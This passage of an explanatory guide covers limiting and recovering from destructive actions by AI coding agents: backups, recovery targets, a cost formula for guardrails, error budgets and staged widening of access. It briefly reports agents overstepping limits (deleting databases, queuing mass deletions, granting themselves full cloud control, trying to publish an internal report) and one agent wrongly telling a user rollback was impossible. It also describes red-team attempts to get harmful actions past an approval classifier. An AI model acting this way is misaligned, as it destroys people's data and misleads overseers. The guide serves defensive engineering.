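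This evidence comes from a survey, so it can't show that AI caused the instability. It also mostly describes people working with chatbots and code suggestions, since 61% of respondents in 2025 said they never used AI in a mode where it makes changes without direct oversight. Agents that release more changes with less supervision could do better or worse. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate the instability.

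### Four ways to get things back

| Method | What it restores | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Code and other files the team has saved in it | Data in databases, and unsaved work |
| Checkpoint | A project as it was when the tool saved it | Changes outside the project, and anything since the last checkpoint |
| Point-in-time restore | A database as it was at a chosen moment | Anything older than the history the host keeps |
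| Separate backup | Whatever the team copied, even if the original account is gone | Changes since the last copy |

Point-in-time restore uses occasional full copies of a database and a log of every change. If an agent deletes a column of addresses at 14:04, the system can recover it by loading the last full copy made before 14:03 and replaying the log up to 14:03.

A replica doesn't offer the same protection. It copies every change from the live database as soon as it can, and that includes deletions.

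The last row of the table matters most when a credential has more power than anyone realised. This happened at PocketOS, where the volume's ordinary backups disappeared from view along with the volume. At least one backup should therefore be kept in an account that the agent's credentials can't access. The program that makes the backups should be able to add new ones but not delete old ones. Some storage services can also lock a backup until a set date, so even an administrator can't delete it sooner.

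The agent must not be able to shorten the backup history either. On Replit, for example, switching from the Pro plan to the cheaper Core plan cuts the history of a production database from 28 days to seven. An agent with access to billing could make that switch to save money.

### How much to lose and how long to wait

A team should set two recovery targets in advance. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the team can accept losing, measured in time. The recovery time objective is how long restoration may take.

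Suppose a company gets 50 sign-ups an hour and backs up its database every night at 02:00. If an agent empties the accounts table at 16:00, the company loses 14 hours of data, or 700 sign-ups. At worst, it could lose 24 hours of data, or 1,200 sign-ups. The support team thinks it could rebuild about 50 by hand from confirmation emails, so the company sets a recovery point objective of one hour. Nightly backups can't meet that objective, but saving the database's change log elsewhere every five minutes would limit the loss to four or five sign-ups at most.

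The time needed to restore the database is easy to underestimate because copying the data is only part of it:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the fault and find the cause | 20 minutes |
| Agree on what to restore | 10 minutes |
| Copy 500 GB at 100 MB per second | 83 minutes |
| Replay the change log | 30 minutes |
| Check the result and reconnect the app | 20 minutes |
| **Total** | **2 hours 43 minutes** |

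If the company can't have its login page down for more than an hour, it needs a faster way to recover. It could keep a second database that deliberately runs an hour behind the live one, so that most of the copying is already done. Splitting the data into smaller databases would also help.

These times are invented. A team can get real ones only by restoring a backup into an empty environment and timing it. Surveys suggest that the totals are often longer. Harness (2026), which sells release software, surveyed 700 engineers and managers. Teams that used AI coding tools several times a day reported taking an average of 7.6 hours to resolve a production incident, compared with 6.3 hours for weekly users. The heavier users also released more often and may have had more complicated systems, so the difference may have little to do with AI.

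Restoring the whole database is often the wrong choice if the fault is a few days old, because it also removes every legitimate change made since then. In the invoice example, the team would do better to restore the old version alongside the live one and copy across only the missing addresses.

### Replit's recovery options

According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a user can return the development database to any checkpoint the agent has created. The user can return the production database to a chosen moment within the last seven or 28 days, depending on the plan. These options are much clearer than what Lemkin faced in 2025, when the agent told him that a rollback was impossible.

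Replit warns that restoring the production database leaves the app's code unchanged, and vice versa. To return both to the same moment, the user has to restore the database, roll the app back to the matching checkpoint and publish it again.

A user in a hurry could easily do only half of this. If the agent's change deleted a column and the user rolls back only the code, the old code will look for a column that no longer exists. The user might also restore the production database but not the development one, which rolling back to a checkpoint restores only if the user selects that option. The development database would then still lack the column, and publishing could delete it from production again. Replit would flag the deletion, but someone who has just restored the column may assume the warning is about the old problem.

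Even 28 days can be too short. If the agent's migration runs on 2 October and the next invoices go out on 1 November, nobody may notice the missing addresses for 30 days. By then Replit would no longer have a version of the database with them. The history has to cover the longest time a loss could go unnoticed. A company with monthly invoices therefore needs more than a month, and a company that uses some data only for its annual accounts needs more than a year. Few hosts keep a full change log that long, but an occasional separate backup is enough for data that rarely changes.

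### Undoing an agent's steps

Researchers have begun to build undo into the agent's tools, so people don't have to restore a whole database after a small mistake. Caper, for example, restores a saved copy of the agent's container if a command does harm.

Undoing a change is relatively simple in a container because nothing else is using the container. In a shared system, other people's work may depend on the change by the time someone wants to undo it. Suppose one agent adds a database column for login attempts, and a second agent then writes a security report that uses it. Removing the column would break the report. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, lists keeping shared state consistent between several agents as an open problem.

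Database transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all, are a partial solution. In PostgreSQL, an agent can delete a column inside a transaction, count the affected rows, and then cancel the transaction to restore the column. But a transaction that changes a table's structure can block everyone else from using that table until it ends. Transactions are therefore suitable for a check that takes a second, but an hour of experiments should run on a database branch.

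Some actions have an opposite that the agent can run later, such as canceling a server it rented or removing a user it added. The team can have the agent write down the opposite action before it acts, and test it in staging. If the agent can't name a working opposite, the action shouldn't count as reversible.

### Where recovery can't replace approval

Teams have good reason to replace some approvals with recovery after mistakes. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes and each approval takes five minutes, or about 83 hours in total. If two of the changes break something and each takes three hours to repair, the repairs take six hours. Approving every change would therefore take more time than it saved, even if the approver caught every fault.

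That calculation counts only the team's time, but mistakes also harm customers. Google's researchers used the 2025 survey to test a version of the argument, that AI makes fixes so fast that unstable releases no longer matter much. They found no evidence that instability did less harm where people used AI more, and it was still associated with worse products and more burnout. The survey covers faulty releases in general, so the argument might still hold for a team with unusually good recovery, but the team would need its own figures to show that.

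For some kinds of harm, restoring the system doesn't help much:

| Harm | What the team can do afterwards | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked password or key | Replace it | Anything someone copied or changed while it worked |
| Leaked customer data | Close the leak and tell the customers | Strangers having the data |
| Email to the wrong people | Send a correction | What recipients learned or did because of it |
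| Mistaken payment | Ask for the money back | Fees, delays and money the recipient won't return |
| Wrong data that nobody notices | Restore the correct data | Decisions people made in the meantime |

A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a short time. A mail service might hold each message for ten minutes, and a payment system might send the day's payments together at 17:00. The agent can then cancel a mistake it notices, but the delay helps only if the agent or a person checks before it ends.

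The team can also release irreversible actions in stages. An agent that has to email 10,000 customers can send the message to 20 of them first. If the message contains the wrong name or a broken link, only 20 people see it. This limits the harm without reversing it, so it works for a clumsy announcement but not for a message that reveals someone's medical records. The team has to prevent leaks, because one copy may do all the damage.

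A team can reasonably rely on recovery instead of prior approval if it can restore everything the action changes, the agent can't damage the backup, someone will notice a fault while the backup still exists, and customers can tolerate the harm in the meantime. The corrected login code meets all four conditions. Deleting `contact_email` fails the third condition unless the team keeps a copy until after the next invoices go out.

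## Setting how tight the limits should be

A guardrail is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs in time and lost work. When a company could afford the harm, a rough formula is enough to compare guardrails:

monthly cost = friction + N × p × (1 − c) × L

- Friction is the cost of the guardrail itself, mostly people's time and the work it prevents.
- N is the number of tasks agents do in a month.
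- p is the chance that a task includes a destructive action that would reach production if nothing caught it.
- c is the share of those actions that the guardrail catches.
- L is the loss from one that gets through.

### A customer database

Suppose a company keeps its customers' records in one database and has agents do 400 tasks a month. One task in 1,000 includes a destructive action, and each destructive action that isn't blocked costs $200,000. With no guardrail, the company should expect 0.4 of these actions a month, for an average monthly loss of $80,000.

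At 25 approval prompts per task, 400 tasks a month produce 10,000 prompts. If each takes ten seconds to answer, developers spend about 28 hours a month on them, which costs $2,778 at $100 an hour. A classifier checking the same 10,000 actions would wrongly block about 40 of them at the 0.4% rate. If a developer takes two minutes to sort out each block, that costs $133.

| Guardrail | Share caught | Expected loss | Friction | Total per month |
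|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Approval prompts | 13.6% | $69,120 | $2,778 | $71,898 |
| Approval classifier | 89% | $8,800 | $133 | $8,933 |
| Isolated backups that cut L to $5,000 | 0% | $2,000 | Cost of the backups | $2,000 plus backups |
| Classifier and isolated backups | 89% | $220 | $133 plus backups | $353 plus backups |

The catch rates come from Anthropic's study of paid testers, and the false-block rate comes from its March tests. The other inputs are invented, so a team should replace them with its own.

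The value of each guardrail depends on which others are already in place. The prompts cost $2,778 and prevent $10,880 of loss without backups, but only $272 with backups. A team that adds good backups should therefore check which of its older prompts are still worth answering.

### A disposable prototype

Suppose the same agents work on a prototype that a developer could rebuild in two hours, so L is $200. The expected loss without any guardrail is $80 a month. The prompts would prevent about $11 of that and still cost $2,778. Even the classifier would cost slightly more in false blocks than it saved.

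This works only if the prototype is disposable. If it holds a production token or real customers' details, L is the value of whatever the agent could reach through it. Lemkin's app was nine days old, but it already held records he wanted back.

### How much the inputs matter

The true value of p could easily be ten times lower than in the example. If p were one task in 10,000, the prompts would prevent $1,088 of loss a month and cost more than twice that. With a $200,000 loss, they save more than they cost only if p is above about one in 3,900.

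The catch rates are uncertain too. If people caught 59.6% of dangerous actions, as in Yan's experiment, the prompts would cut the expected loss to $32,320. If the classifier missed 70.3% of them, as it did with Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, the expected loss would be $56,240.

The case for backups depends less on these guesses. Even at one task in 10,000, backups would prevent $7,800 of loss a month, and they don't require anyone to spot the dangerous command. But if one restore in 20 failed and the company then lost the full $200,000, the expected loss would rise from $2,000 to $5,900 a month.

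The formula also treats the number of tasks as fixed. If a classifier saves enough time for the agents to do 500 tasks instead of 400, the expected loss with the classifier rises from $8,800 to $11,000. That may still be worthwhile, but the comparison has to include the value of the extra 100 tasks.

### What an average hides

The $8,800 monthly loss is an average. With the classifier and no backups, the company in the example would lose nothing in most months and $200,000 in a few. Over a year, it would have about a 41% chance of at least one such loss. If it has only $150,000 in the bank, that is roughly its chance of going out of business.

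With backups and no classifier, the company would have about five accidents a year, each costing $5,000, which would be annoying but survivable.

A team should therefore start with the worst case. If the organisation couldn't bear that loss, the team should make the action unavailable or reduce the possible loss, even if doing so doesn't seem worth the money on average. It can then use the formula to choose among the remaining options.

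L should also include losses to others, such as the car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS. A company that counts only its own repair costs will set its limits too loosely.

### Settings for four kinds of system

| System | Main concern | What the agent can do | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Wasted time | Anything inside a sandbox with invented data and a spending cap | Nothing |
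| Internal tool | Employees who can't work | Release changes that pass automated tests, with backups and a classifier for work outside the sandbox | Deleting data and reading staff's personal details |
| Customer service | Lost data, leaks and lost custom | Release small, reversible changes with narrow credentials | Deletions, bulk emails, and releases that are hard to reverse |
| Critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | Harm to the public | Read copies of the data, test changes on a simulation and propose them | Every change to the live system |

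If an accident with an internal tool costs $5,000 in lost working time, the expected loss is $2,000 a month. Constant prompts would then cost more than the losses they prevent, but a classifier is probably worthwhile. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Understanding error budget overspend*, accept that a company may knowingly let such a tool fail more often than its target allows, because delaying new versions could cost the company more than the inconvenience to employees.

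The right limits also differ among services with paying customers. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, the company set a lower availability target for YouTube in 2006 than for its business products, because YouTube was still changing quickly and new features mattered more. A young service could similarly let agents release small changes with less review, but it should protect customers' data just as strictly.

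The formula is of little use for critical infrastructure, because nobody can put a reliable price on a hospital losing power. The agent can still do a lot of work there, such as looking for faults in recorded data, but it shouldn't hold a credential that lets it change the live system.

Most companies have several of these systems, and one agent may work on all of them in a day. Each system should therefore have its own setting, which applies to any agent working on it. If two systems share a database, both should use the stricter of their two settings.

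### Error budgets

Google's reliability engineers use an error budget, the amount of failure a service is allowed, to adjust how cautiously they release software. A service that has to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for 43.2 minutes in 30 days, according to Google's *Availability Table*.

Developers can keep releasing new versions while some of the budget remains. If they use it up, they pause releases and work on reliability. Developers usually want to release more than reliability engineers do, so agreeing in advance to go by a measured figure saves them from arguing about every release.

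The budget also shows when a team is being too careful. Google wants its services to exceed their targets only slightly, since extra reliability takes time away from new features. A team whose agents have released changes for months without using any of the budget could try letting more changes through without human review.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) shows how this might work for a game. If the service exceeds its error budget over four weeks, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, or about eight minutes of downtime at a 99.9% target, the team must investigate it and make at least one top-priority fix for its cause.

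Stopping releases completely is also risky. Google (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable afterwards. Agents could make those changes pile up much faster. It's usually better to slow releases down, for example by making them smaller or having a person review more of them.

Google is doing something similar with its own agents. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe a check that assesses the risk of each action an agent proposes in production, taking into account the error budget, the time of day and any incidents under way. If the risk looks high, the system sends the action to a person instead of letting the agent carry it out.

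Error budgets suit faulty releases, but they are a poor measure of the worst things agents do. A leak of customers' data may cause no downtime. Google makes this point with an app that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the fault while the app keeps running, but Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down if the app shows one user's contacts to another.

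A single deletion can also use up far more than a month's downtime budget. PocketOS waited about three days for its data, which is as much downtime as a 99.9% target allows in 100 months, so a team couldn't make up for it by being careful the next month.

A team can therefore use an error budget to decide how fast agents release reversible changes. It shouldn't set an acceptable number of leaks or permanent losses, and it should investigate near misses instead of waiting for an accident.

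### What to measure

| Measure | How to get it | Sign that limits are too tight | Sign that limits are too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks | Check a sample of blocked actions each month | Most were harmless, and developers lose hours to them | Planted dangerous requests get through |
| Waiting time | Time each request from asking to answer | Easily reversed changes wait overnight | People approve deletions within seconds |
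| Bypass rate | Count sessions with checks turned off or broad permissions | People bypass checks for routine, harmless work | Bypassed sessions can reach production |
| Near misses | Record each dangerous action that a guardrail stopped, and which guardrail stopped it | Several guardrails keep stopping the same action | Only the last remaining guardrail stopped it |
| Tested restores | Restore a backup and time it | Restores are fast and complete, but people still approve every reversible change | The last test failed, took too long or happened a year ago |

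The table gives no universal thresholds because the right ones depend on the system. A false-block rate of 1% is trivial if the agent recovers by itself in seconds, but serious if each block stops an overnight run. Converting the figures to hours makes them easier to compare.

A high bypass rate suggests that the limits are too tight, and it leaves the agent less restricted than the team intended. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. Banning the bypass would fix only the second problem, so the team should also find out which prompts people were avoiding and remove the ones that protect nothing of value.

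A team should count interruptions as well as manual approvals when it measures supervision, because people may approve fewer actions and still be supervising the agent. According to Anthropic, experienced users let Claude Code act without manual approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often.

Near misses are often the most useful of these measures, because they show what would have happened with one guardrail fewer. Anthropic describes three from its own staff's use of auto mode:

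- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, an agent tried to stop processes in about 2,000 places at once and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.
- An agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

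These cases are successes for the classifier, as Anthropic says, but they also suggest other limits to tighten. In the third case, for example, the agent apparently had a credential that let it grant full control of the account, since otherwise the mistake would not have mattered. Removing that permission would protect the account the next time the classifier misses such a mistake.

The easiest way to find out which experiments people never tried is to ask them. If three developers independently mention that they gave up on testing a new database because access took a week, the team should find a faster way to grant it.

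The team also has to repeat its tests after changing a guardrail. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, tried to get harmful actions past Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's artificial attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A test made up only of the earlier failures would have shown only the improvement.

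### When to widen access

Even after an agent completes 400 tasks without a destructive action, its true rate of such actions could plausibly be as high as one in 130 tasks. A team needs about 3,000 tasks without one to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. At 400 tasks a month, that takes seven and a half months, and some of the evidence no longer applies if the team switches to another model.

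Most teams therefore can't prove from their own experience that an agent is careful enough. But they can check in an afternoon that a backup restores or that a credential doesn't work in production. These checks deserve more weight in the decision than a few months without an incident.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google widens access in stages. An agent first investigates problems and leaves the action to a person. Later it can carry out an action once a person approves it, and eventually it can act alone in specific, well-understood situations.

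To reach that stage, the agent must make proposals that match answers human experts have checked. A proposal to "roll back" counts as correct only if it names the exact program and version. Google's agent for production incidents now acts alone on minor incidents and asks about critical operations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run in thousands of incidents but give no failure rate for the actions it took alone, so their account is more useful as a description of the procedure than as evidence that it is safe.

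A smaller team could widen access for one type of action, in one environment, when all of these are true:

1. The agent has proposed the action many times, and the person responsible has compared each proposal with what they would have done. Some planted bad proposals show whether that person is still paying attention.
2. The team has recently undone the action's worst result in a test.
3. Someone on duty can stop every agent and withdraw its access. Google has a "Red Button" for this.
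4. The team has set a date to look at the decision again.

Suppose an agent has proposed 60 restarts of the login service, and the developer on call agreed with all but one, which was proposed during a migration, when a restart would have made things worse. The team could let the agent restart the service by itself except during migrations, but this record doesn't justify letting it change the database.

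Teams should be as ready to narrow an agent's access as to widen it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends continuous evaluation to decide both when to expand an agent's role and when to cut it back. In one of its invented examples, a company reviewed a purchasing agent's permissions only on the day the agent started. Other agents came to rely on it, and an attacker who compromised one of its minor tools was able to change contracts and approve payments.

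After an accident, it is better to put one limit close to the thing that was damaged than to add approval prompts everywhere. A team that tightens a limit in a hurry should write down why and set an end date, so the limit doesn't outlast the problem. It should also record its reasons for loosening a limit. Hilton and colleagues warn teams against using "users don't really care" as a reason to raise an error budget every period, and an agent's permissions can grow gradually in the same way.

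### The 25% figure

Loosening limits should let people get more done, but there is little good evidence of how much. The most prominent figure is Anthropic's claim that auto mode users among its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic attributes this to fewer interruptions.

The same gap could appear even if auto mode had no effect. Suppose a company has 100 developers, of whom 35 ship 20 pull requests a month and 65 ship 10, whatever tools they use. If 25 developers from each group choose auto mode, its users average 15 pull requests. The other 50 average 12, so the auto mode users ship 25% more.

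Without details of Anthropic's comparison group, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from such differences. Auto mode may well save time. Anthropic also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That is a more direct effect of removing prompts, but it doesn't necessarily mean Claude gets more done.

A company can run a fairer test on its own developers by drawing lots to decide who uses auto mode for the first month, then swapping the two groups for the second. It should count changes that reached users and stayed there, along with near misses and time spent on review. With only ten developers the result would still be rough, but those keen on the new feature couldn't choose to be in the group that used it first.

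### Wider autonomy or stricter gates

Max McGuinness, Mikaela Grace and three colleagues at Anthropic argue for giving agents wider autonomy. Agents can now do work that used to require a person or even a team, so companies lose more by keeping agents away from it than they once did. The five think the benefits of adoption far outweigh the risks, as long as companies cap the damage an agent can do.

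Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, an Anthropic customer, describes starting an agent at 10 p.m., letting it work until 5 a.m., and having three pull requests ready in the morning. His team gives such agents tasks with a measurable score so they can tell which experiments helped. Nuro's engineers still block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders.

At Garner Health, all 550 employees have Claude Code. Evan Magnussen, who manages its engineering platform, says his confidence comes from standard workflows and records of what the agents do. He told Anthropic it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without such records. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode for production work, weighs the time he saves against how catastrophic a plausible mistake would be, much as the formula does.

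Governments have been more cautious. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. A person should approve actions where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as deleting important records, and the agent should not decide which actions those are. Until standards mature, the agencies recommend putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task is needed at all before automating it.

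Singapore's January 2026 guidance is similar. IMDA, the government body that developed it, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. The audits are sensible because Anthropic's testers blocked so few dangerous commands.

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have measured what their advice would cost or save. Anthropic's evidence comes from customers it chose, and the agencies' comes from invented scenarios. Anthropic also profits from wider use of AI, while the agencies lose nothing if a company releases its products late.

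In practice, the agencies and McGuinness and his colleagues disagree less than their general statements suggest. Both groups want narrow access and human review of dangerous changes to production. They differ mainly over what counts as low risk. The agencies look mostly at the task and how sensitive the system is, while McGuinness and his colleagues look at how much damage the agent could do once it is contained. For example, repairing a payment system is a sensitive task, but an agent that does it in a sandbox with invented payments can't harm a customer.

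McGuinness's approach is better when a team can test the containment and bear the damage from the accidents that remain. That covers most experiments and many reversible changes to customer services. The agencies wrote for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Mistakes there affect people who never agreed to the risk, and may be impossible to reverse. The agencies' stricter advice is right for those systems, even if it sometimes delays an agent's repair until morning.
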